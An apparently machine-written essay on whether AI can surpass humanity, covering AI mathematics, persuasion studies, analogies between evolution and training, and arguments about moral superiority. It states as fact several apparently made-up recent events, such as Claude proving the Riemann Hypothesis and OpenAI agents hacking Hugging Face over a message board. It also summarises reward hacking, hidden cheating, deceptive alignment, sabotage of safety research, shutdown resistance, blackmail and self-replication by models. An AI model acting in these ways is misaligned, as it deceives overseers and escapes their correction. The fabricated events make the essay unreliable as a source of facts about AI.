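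Companies have announced much bigger successes outside this test. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more followed in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid.

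This is the best evidence so far that AI has helped to do something that mathematicians as a whole had failed to do. But Alpöge and Claude worked together, so we can't tell from the result what Claude could have done alone. And hours after Alpöge announced the result, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians were still checking the draft at the time of the report. If it is correct, human effort without AI reached the same result at about the same time.

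djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, holds that frontier AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. As an individual comparison, this is reasonable, since no single mathematician has settled so many open problems in so many fields within a few months. As a collective comparison it is less clear, because many of the solutions came from people using AI heavily, and people chose the problems and built the mathematics that the proofs rely on.

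Lean also checks less than it may appear to. It can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Similarly, a sorting program that returned an empty list passed its test without sorting anything. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reports that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but a reader who trusted the paper because of the Lean certificate would have been relying on a check of a different proof.

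### Where no reliable check exists

No program can determine whether an essay is wise or a research idea is worth pursuing. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to judge the first model's answers. OpenAI researchers showed in 2022 how this can go wrong. They used one large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to predict its scores. When they optimised a language model to score highly on a smaller model, the smaller model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose for a time and then fell because the language model had begun to exploit the smaller model's mistakes.

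In another experiment, in 2023, OpenAI researchers tested whether a strong model must inherit the mistakes of a weak supervisor. They had a small model label examples, often wrongly, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap this closed between the small model's score and the score the large model would get with correct labels. For example, if those scores are 60 and 90 per cent, a large model that scores 75 has closed half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 closed up to about 80 per cent of the gap when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the labels. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the simplest version of the method closed only about 10 per cent.

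The large model could outperform its supervisor because it had already learned much from its earlier training on text. The supervisor's labels mainly showed it which task to perform. So weak supervision can bring out an ability that a model already has, but this experiment gives little evidence that it can create one. The large model also surpassed only the small model, and it usually performed worse than it would have with correct labels.

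*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists a successor, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. The agents improved on a limited human effort at the same task, but a program scored them on how well the final model performed. This gave them the kind of reliable check that weak-to-strong supervision is supposed to do without.

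Kirgis and colleagues tested what AI agents can do when success isn't measured by a single number. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and money for computer chips. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

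The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped their best ideas after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When an AI reviewer rejected their drafts, they added caveats to the findings they had instead of looking for better ones.

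The AI reviewer raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, which suggests that developers could use such reviewers as a check for training. But since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would recognise a good one. The study is also small, and its human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. The study compared the agents with small teams that had worked on each question for months, not with a lone researcher or the whole field.

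### Arguing with debating champions

Researchers can test persuasion by measuring whether people change their minds, though it has no formal check like Lean. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI arguing for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

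The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had outperformed them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did. Across these two studies, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In another study, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

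The AI led because it wrote more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Whether the AI counts as better at persuasion therefore depends on the task. A campaign that wants to change minds by text message has no reason to slow its software down, but someone comparing how skilfully people and AI argue does.

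Every debater typed alone, so the comparison is only with individuals. A team with a researcher and a fast typist might have closed some of the gap. The debates were also only in text, so the result doesn't show how the AI would do in a debating hall.

### Models as cultural technologies

In a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that large AI models are a new cultural and social technology, and that people misunderstand them when they see them as intelligent agents in the making. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. Hayek described how a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text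 into something anyone can ask questions.

This view fits pooling and selection well. If a chatbot can answer more legal questions than a cryptographer and more cryptography questions than a lawyer, that is no stranger than a library holding more than any of its readers has read. Comparing the chatbot with any one person then seems to matter little, since nobody thinks an encyclopaedia is superior to its contributors. The view also raises practical questions, such as whose writing a model draws on and who profits from it.

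The view that AI models are a technology for reorganising what people already have fits less well when a system learns by practising against a check. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so its play was not a summary of them. A new proof that passes Lean's checks is not a summary of existing writing either. A defender could reply that telescopes are also technology and show people things nobody knew, but that reply concedes that a model can do more than reorganise what people already have. AlphaProof Nexus shows that existing human work still matters when a system produces something new. It succeeded mainly in fields where people had already built a large library of formal results, though the nine proofs it found were not in that library.

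## Where comparisons between evolution and AI hold and fail

A language model trained against an automatic check resembles the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip, because nobody wrote the finished design of either. Many people draw conclusions from this resemblance about what advanced AI systems will want. They use two different comparisons with evolution and often fail to distinguish them.

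In the *training analogy*, training does to one model what natural selection did to the human species, which bears on the goals the model might come to have. In the *market analogy*, AI systems form a population, and developers, customers and users determine which kinds become more common. Either analogy could hold while the other fails, so each needs its own evidence.

### What corresponds to what in training

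Developers train most neural networks by *gradient descent*. They choose a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss, and run the network on some examples. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training changes all the parameters at once by the rule

new value = old value − (step size × slope)

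and repeats this many times with fresh examples. The parts of the analogy line up as follows:

| | Human evolution | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Nothing in ordinary gradient descent, which keeps one network and calculates how to change it |
| Inheritance | Genes | The parameters, which carry over from each step to the next |
| Selection | Some individuals leave more offspring than others | The loss or reward, which developers choose |
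| Environment | Wherever people's ancestors lived | The training data and tasks, which developers also choose |
| Learning within a lifetime | Each brain learns from birth, and most of what it learns dies with it | Nothing separate, apart from what a model picks up within one conversation |

Training a model by having it attempt problems with checkable answers involves something closer to evolutionary variation, but the variation is among the attempted solutions of a single model.

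### Why people don't want what evolution selected for

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms usually used in the analogy between evolution and training. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well by some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters. It might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, called a *mesa-optimiser*, whose objective might differ from the one used to train it.

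They illustrate this with human evolution, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes.
2. It did not give them a general desire to pass on their genes. It gave them desires for such things as sweet food and sex, which tended to produce descendants in the conditions of the time.
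3. Conditions changed, and people now satisfy those desires with ice cream and contraception.
4. Training likewise favours whatever scores well, without directly choosing what a network aims at.
5. So a trained network might acquire aims that merely went along with high scores, and keep pursuing them when conditions change.

Hubinger and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. Going to the door and going to anything red then earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent might skilfully find its way to a red object instead of the door. They call this mismatch between the agent's learned goal and the reward an *inner alignment* problem. An *outer alignment* problem arises when the reward itself differs from what the programmers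 want.

Lauro Langosco and his colleagues reported a real case in 2022. They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end.

The conclusion that trained systems might acquire unintended aims is therefore secure. Yudkowsky and Soares claim far more. According to Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Human evolution alone can't support that claim, because a single case doesn't show how often such mismatches occur or how large they are. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as "an evocative analogy"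 and, to some extent, an existence proof.

People also dispute whether humans are a case of failure. The researcher Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that a species with eight billion members has done very well by evolution's standard. Falling birth rates in rich countries are evidence against this. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people misdescribe the standard, since natural selection acts on units of heredity and not on particular DNA molecules. This difficulty doesn't arise with a neural network, because its loss is written in the code.

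### What a genome cannot pass on

The best-known critic of the analogy is the AI researcher Quintin Pope. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes the claim that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead as humans' did. Pope argues that the human leap happened because culture removed a bottleneck. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection changes the genome only slightly in each generation. Knowledge built up much faster once people could pass on what they had learned. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, because what a network learns stays in its parameters.

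The same difference matters for goals. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, which is too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes can influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but people's particular wants form during their lives, from experiences that natural selection did not determine. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a neural network's connections directly.

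In an essay published a month earlier, Pope applied this to ice cream. Modern people grow up with ice cream, and its sweetness rewards them for eating it. They were not trained by evolution on the savannah and then released into a modern city. The equivalent in AI would be to train a new network in a world full of ice cream and reward it for eating some, so it would be no surprise if the network wanted more. Developers who dislike that result can change the data or the reward.

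This is a good reply to the ice cream example, but it doesn't solve the problem of the red doors. If two aims earn the same reward in every training example, the reward doesn't favour either one, however precisely training adjusts the parameters. Developers can add blue doors to the data, but only if they anticipate the problem.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would exclude almost every argument from precedent. According to the response, he discards the human case because we understand its mechanism and that mechanism doesn't apply directly to AI. Pope's title does overstate his case, but knowing why something happened helps us judge where it might happen again. For example, a flood caused by a broken dam gives little reason to fear a flood in a town without a dam.

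In *The Standard Analogy*, an imagined dialogue, the pessimist defends the comparison with evolution. He grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but says the differences are irrelevant to the lessons he draws. He cites human evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it. This is a reason to take the case seriously, but the differences are still relevant because, if developers can correct a network's aims directly, they have a remedy that natural selection lacked.

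### Breeders in place of nature

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar suggestion in 2022. He thought that if the smartest friendly humans of the day kept carefully breeding people for friendliness, the process would plausibly not break down until people's abilities far exceeded those of any human today.

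Experience with animals partly supports this. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev's team in Siberia began to breed foxes for tameness, and within a few decades many of the foxes wagged their tails and sought out people. Some also had floppy ears or patchy coats, though the team hadn't selected for these traits. Later researchers found that some of these traits were probably already present in the farm foxes the team started with, so breeding for tameness may not have produced them.

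A fox can't work out that experimenters are selecting for tameness and act tame until they have chosen it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that an advanced model could do the equivalent, by understanding the training objective and scoring well on it only as a means to some other end. They call this *deceptive alignment*. Training would then favour a model that only appears friendly as much as one that is.

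Mechanize objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The objection is fair if they treat an AI's bad behaviour as support for their view and its good behaviour as a disguise. But researchers can test the more modest claim that training on an imperfect measure produces aims or habits that nobody chose.

### What models learn instead of the task

In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training for coding tasks had learned to pass tests by cheating, for example by exiting the program before all the tests had run. The model often stated its plan in its written reasoning, so a second model could catch it. When the researchers penalised the model in training for writing such plans, it eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

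METR found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 in June 2025. The model tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of attempts on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 per cent on a larger and more varied set of software tasks. METR noted that o3 had access to the scoring method in the research tasks. When asked whether this kind of cheating followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

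These results are strong evidence that models will pursue a proxy for what developers want, but weaker evidence for the training analogy. The cheating earned reward, so the models learned what their developers had actually rewarded, just as GenProg's sorting program learned to return an empty list. This is a failure of outer alignment, and contraception would be comparable only if it increased the number of a person's descendants.

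An Anthropic study from November 2025 comes closer to the human case. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

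In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depended on an association the model had learned from human writing, where people who cheat often do other bad things. Natural selection has no equivalent remedy, since nobody could have told our ancestors how to interpret their taste for sugar. The study shows only that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, because the researchers chose the vulnerable tasks and supplied the documents.

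Training on human writing also makes other evidence harder to interpret. In some tests, models have resisted being shut down or threatened to reveal secrets. *Instrumental succession* argues that this behaviour is better explained by imitation of how people in the training text try to survive than by a drive the models have acquired. That may be right, but imitated blackmail can still do harm if the model has access to someone's email.

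METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in July 2026, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Their developers had not foreseen this, but we cannot tell from unforeseen behaviour alone whether training gave a model the wrong goal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. We would learn more about the analogy between evolution and training from that than from another comparison with the human taste for ice cream.

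### AI systems as a competing population

The market analogy doesn't require training to resemble evolution. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions. Chrome gained users as it added features, Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same base as Chrome.

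| | Wild animals | AI systems on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation and the mixing of genes, without regard to what would help | Different models, versions and instructions, mostly designed for a purpose |
| Inheritance | Genes, usually from one or two parents | Reused code, parameters, data and methods, often from rivals |
| Selection | Differences in survival and breeding | Developers' decisions, customers' choices and regulation |
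| Environment | The habitat, including predators and competitors | Markets, laws and the available computers |
| Control of reproduction | The animals themselves | Nothing in the AI systems, since people decide what to copy |

Hendrycks argues that competition in this population will favour selfishness, even if nobody wants selfish agents. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and some profitable things the first can't, so other companies copy it. Companies will also be slow to switch off agents that their daily operations depend on, so such agents tend to last.

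He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much an individual's successors differ from it in the trait. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, and E is the average over the population.

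Suppose there are 50 strict agents and 50 lax ones, and each strict agent has two successors while each lax agent has three. The successors are 100 strict agents and 150 lax ones, so the lax share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The first term of the equation gives this ten-point rise. Now suppose developers retrain a third of the lax agents' successors to be strict. There are then 150 strict successors and 100 lax ones, so the lax share falls to 40 per cent even though lax agents left more successors. The second term, which covers changes between an agent and its successors, outweighs the first.

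The equation holds whatever the numbers are, so it can't show that selfishness will spread. Hendrycks also has to show that lax agents do better even after their owners have paid fines and lost customers, and that developers won't train the trait away. His main historical evidence is that developers moved from programs like Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that perform better but nobody fully understands. This shows that competition can lead developers to give up a useful safety property, but a system that people don't understand isn't necessarily selfish.

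### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. They argue that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and that AI systems are domesticated because people control their reproduction. GPT-5's developers decided what to build and release; the model did not emerge from competition among varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

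Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction determines which traits we should expect. They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe, since people breed dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must erode safety. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. The comparison works where customers bear the harm and can see it. But a company may profit from an AI agent that quietly breaks the law, when the people harmed are not its customers and may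 never find out. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

They answer that the worry about a clever system pretending to be docile in order to get selected assumes the system is already selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to prove. They are right about the market analogy alone, but training might produce an unwanted aim by accident, and competition might then spread it. Another argument for expecting self-preservation uses neither analogy. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) sums it up with Stuart Russell's line, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, if it can plan well enough to see this.

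Hendrycks's conclusion would follow if selfish systems still spread faster after customers, courts and regulators react, if their successors are selfish too, and if competition prevents every developer from holding back. Boudry and Friederich would be right if people keep control of copying, can detect the traits they want to remove, and are willing to give up the profits to remove them.

### The argument in 2026

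In a 2026 paper (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They think current research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers several of their objections. One is that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easily people can control them, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability alone doesn't make a system hard to control. But a chess program only outputs moves, while an agent with access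 to a company's bank account has many more ways to cause trouble.

Another objection is that anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose parameters are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry points out that medieval crops also had thousands of breeders and no central plan. He accepts that some people will breed harmful AI, but he blames their intentions rather than blind evolution. The distinction matters for predicting what such systems will be like.

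Boudry then published a commentary, and *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, but ten million uses would produce about 100 catastrophes.

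In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this carries some risk but says all breeders worked this way until recently, since they knew nothing about genes. Their record is mixed. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but contained so much of a natural poison that it was withdrawn three years later.

Boudry's more basic reply is that real deception serves the deceiver's interests, and a language model has none. A moth with misleading wing markings leaves more offspring if they work, but he holds that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

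Both training and the market can favour AI models that mislead people. During training, if an answer fools the grader, the model becomes more likely to give similar ones. After release, a model that pleases customers by misleading them may stay on sale for longer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in trials seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. After its release, people complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

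Both sides can cite this case as support. Users' approval had favoured flattery that the developer didn't want, as Hendrycks would expect, and the developer then removed it, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. The flattery was also easier to notice than a hidden flaw would be. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many attached users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users' attachment had kept it in use for an extra six months, but people still decided when to withdraw it.

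The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, is a purer case of breeding. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has them rewrite their own code, and scores the results. Its best agents went from solving 20 per cent of a set of software problems to solving 50 per cent. Müller and his colleagues had cited it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the tests. Even so, human control of selection did not ensure that the researchers got what they wanted. In one experiment, they wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used software tools, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' code used to detect such claims.

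### If systems begin to copy themselves

Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems escaped human control and reproduced on their own. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. Selection cannot act on identical copies, which is why Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian. For selection to act on AI systems, their copies would also have to differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread.

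Simple programs have met these conditions inside sealed research systems. In one called Tierra, programs that competed for memory and processing time evolved into parasites, and then into parasites of parasites. If something similar happened on the open internet, attempts to destroy the programs could make matters worse, because the programs best at evading destruction would survive, as resistant bacteria survive antibiotics. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape in this way eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of the world. But computer viruses can't plan, so their record may be a poor guide.

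The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the possible harm is irreversible. Boudry objects that people have done great harm by using this principle to block nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a measurable test for when a system has become able to evolve, which the labels "breeder" and "feral" do not provide.

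### Which inferences each analogy supports

The training analogy supports these inferences:

- Selecting for one result can produce a system that aims at something else.
- A system that behaves well in training may behave differently when conditions change.

The market analogy supports these:

- A trait that helps AI systems spread will become more common if later versions keep it, even if nobody wants it.
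- If systems copy themselves with inherited variations, an imperfect attempt to eliminate them will favour those that evade it.

The following need direct evidence about AI systems:

- how often training produces unintended aims, and how far they differ from the intended ones
- whether a model that resists shutdown has a lasting aim of its own or is imitating people
- whether deceptive or power-seeking systems gain more customers than they lose
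- whether developers can detect such traits and remove them without merely teaching models to hide them
- whether any AI systems outside human control are copying themselves with variations that their copies inherit

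## Whether better performance makes the artefact superior

Some people who expect AI systems to outperform humanity conclude that such systems would be our superiors and ought to take our place. Test scores alone cannot establish this. Someone would also have to combine many different abilities into a single ranking and show that whatever ranks higher matters more.

### Adding up strengths and weaknesses

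The roboticist Hans Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, made a rough comparison that shows why the ranking is difficult. He reckoned that an average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving the world and moving around in it. If each factor of ten counts as one point, a bookkeeper and a furniture remover could reasonably total his figures like this:

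| Ability | Computer compared with a person | Points | Bookkeeper's weights | Remover's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A million times better | +6 | 70% | 10% |
| Chess and similar reasoning | About equal | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Perception and movement | A million times worse | −6 | 10% | 80% |
| **Weighted total** | | | **+3.6** | **−4.2** |

The computer is well ahead for the bookkeeper and well behind for the remover. Equal weights give an exact tie, but only on this choice of scale. If we average the original ratios instead of the points, the computer is about 333,000 times as good as a person, and if we average the inverse ratios, the person is about 333,000 times as good as the computer.

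Moravec gave perception and movement a lot of weight because animals have been evolving these skills for hundreds of millions of years, whereas he believed rational thought might be less than 100,000 years old. People fail to appreciate the older skills because everyone has them. But we can't infer how much a skill should count from how difficult it is. Cows can live on grass, which is a considerable chemical feat, but few people rank cows above themselves because of it.

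The weights don't matter if one side is at least as good at everything on the list and better at something. Chess programs have long outplayed people, so the middle row favours the machine, and each time AI systems overtake people in another ability, fewer sets of weights put people ahead. But someone still has to choose what goes on the list, and a list of tasks that employers pay for will omit much of what people value in one another.

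### Judging by the makers' standards

Because people choose the list and the weights, it may seem that no artefact can be superior to them. On this argument, an artefact is better only by some standard, and its makers supply that standard, so it remains subordinate to them however well it scores.

There is some truth in this. The bookkeeper can lose interest in arithmetic and get rid of the computer, and the computer gains no similar power over her however well it scores. But being able to set a test is different from being able to pass it. The officials who fixed the length of the marathon can't outrun the winner, and Kasparov lost to Deep Blue even though people had written the rules.

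People can also change how much an ability counts towards superiority after a machine beats them at it, for example by deciding that chess never required much intelligence. Sometimes they have learned something about chess. But if they would have made such a change after any defeat, their ranking is not evidence about the machine, because they would have ranked people first whatever it did.

The argument is weaker still if an artefact could have standards of its own. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, considers whether people should eventually hand control of the future to AIs. It discusses the worry that AIs might discover moral truths so alien that acting on them would be bad by present human standards. If such truths exist, the makers' standards are mistaken, and having set them doesn't make them right. Otherwise, an AI's standards have no obvious authority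 over ours, and we would have two rankings with no neutral way to choose between them.

### Who deserves the credit

Another way to deny that an artefact has surpassed its makers is to credit them with everything it does, because they built the process. Samuel's remark that only what people put into a machine comes out of it suggests this view.

Bobby Fischer's career is a useful comparison. As a boy in Brooklyn he took lessons from Carmine Nigro, a strong local player, and in 1972 he became world champion. Nigro deserves credit for the lessons, but he didn't win the title. Neither did Fischer's mother, who gave him half his genes and brought him up, and whoever carved the chess pieces deserves no credit for the moves.

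We do not give Nigro the title because his lessons do not explain the moves Fischer later found, and because Fischer understood his own moves and was responsible for them. A mother's contribution is more fundamental than a teacher's but even less specific, since she did not choose which genes to pass on, let alone design a talent for chess. In both cases there is also another person to praise, Fischer himself.

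By contrast, when a crane lifts steel beams that its designer could never lift, we praise the designer or the driver. The crane has no reasons for what it does and cannot take pride in it, so only people can receive the credit. It still lifts more than its designer, just as Fischer still played better than Nigro.

A trained AI model resembles Fischer in that its engineers did not choose its particular answers and often could not have found them. It may also resemble the crane, since people disagree about whether it understands or is responsible for anything. More impressive answers would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what kind of thing the model is.

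If building a process were enough to earn credit for all its results, Samuel's teachers would deserve the credit for his checkers program. Turing raised the same question about his own teachers. Someone who credits the creators can reply that people, unlike programs, are responsible for their choices. That is reasonable, though mathematicians may still disagree about how much credit for the Riemann proof should go to Levent Alpöge, to Claude's engineers, or to the people whose work Claude learned from. As with AlphaGo's move 37, who gets the credit doesn't affect how good the result is. Anyone who credits a company with its model's discoveries should also be ready to blame it when its agents break into another company's computers.

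### Instruments and persons

Aristotle thought of a tool as existing for the sake of its user. On this view, improving a tool makes it serve its user better, but its value still derives from the user's purposes. This fits calculators and cranes. In the *Politics*, he imagined shuttles that could weave by themselves and remarked that masters would then have no need of slaves.

The remark also shows why the view shouldn't be applied to everything that serves a purpose. Aristotle regarded a slave as a living tool, although slaves had lives and purposes of their own. The reason for bringing something into existence doesn't determine how much it matters afterwards. Marissa Ayala mattered as much as any other child, although her Californian parents had her in 1990 in the hope that she could donate bone marrow to her teenage sister, who had leukaemia. The transplant took place the following year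 and succeeded.

Immanuel Kant, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), distinguished things that have a price, which we can replace with something of equal value, from persons, who have dignity and are irreplaceable. Dignity rests on the capacity to act on moral principles that one recognises for oneself, and it doesn't increase with talent. Kasparov has no more dignity than Joseph Hoane, whom any ordinary chess program could easily beat.

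If Kant is right, better performance can never make an artefact superior in worth. A machine that lacks the moral capacity has no dignity, even if it can prove every theorem that people can. If it had that capacity, it would be our equal. Kant would probably have doubted that a machine could have it. He wrote that if our freedom amounted only to being moved by our own ideas, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once someone has wound it up.

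The usual objection is that newborn babies cannot act on moral principles either. Some of Kant's defenders reply that babies belong to a species whose members normally can. This reply lets babies qualify, but an artefact that could itself act on moral principles would still qualify without belonging to such a species.

Jeremy Bentham proposed a different test in 1789, when he wrote that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer. By this test, a mouse matters for its own sake and Deep Blue did not, despite its skill at chess. An artefact that could suffer would also matter, regardless of who made it or why.

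An artefact might even matter more than its makers, at least in total. Peter Singer holds that we should give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a painkiller that works on both people and machines, and must give it to either a person with a mild headache or a machine in agony. On Singer's principle, the machine should get it. If machines could feel far more than people do, or if someone could copy a feeling machine a million times, their interests might outweigh everyone else's. Robert Nozick used a similar case in 1974 to object to utilitarianism. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much more from every resource than other people lose that utilitarianism would require them to sacrifice everything to it. Some utilitarians accept this conclusion, while some of Bentham's critics add rights that no total of interests can override.

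Even here, the machine's claim rests on what it feels, not on what it can do. Nobody has a reliable test of whether an AI system feels anything. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Charles Platt reports that Moravec avoided the problem by saying that a robot could be programmed to act as if it were conscious and to claim that it was. Moravec then asked how anyone could prove that it wasn't. Perhaps nobody could, but a robot's claim to be conscious is no evidence that it is if we programmed it to make that claim. Models that learn from human writing present a similar difficulty, since people often write about their feelings.

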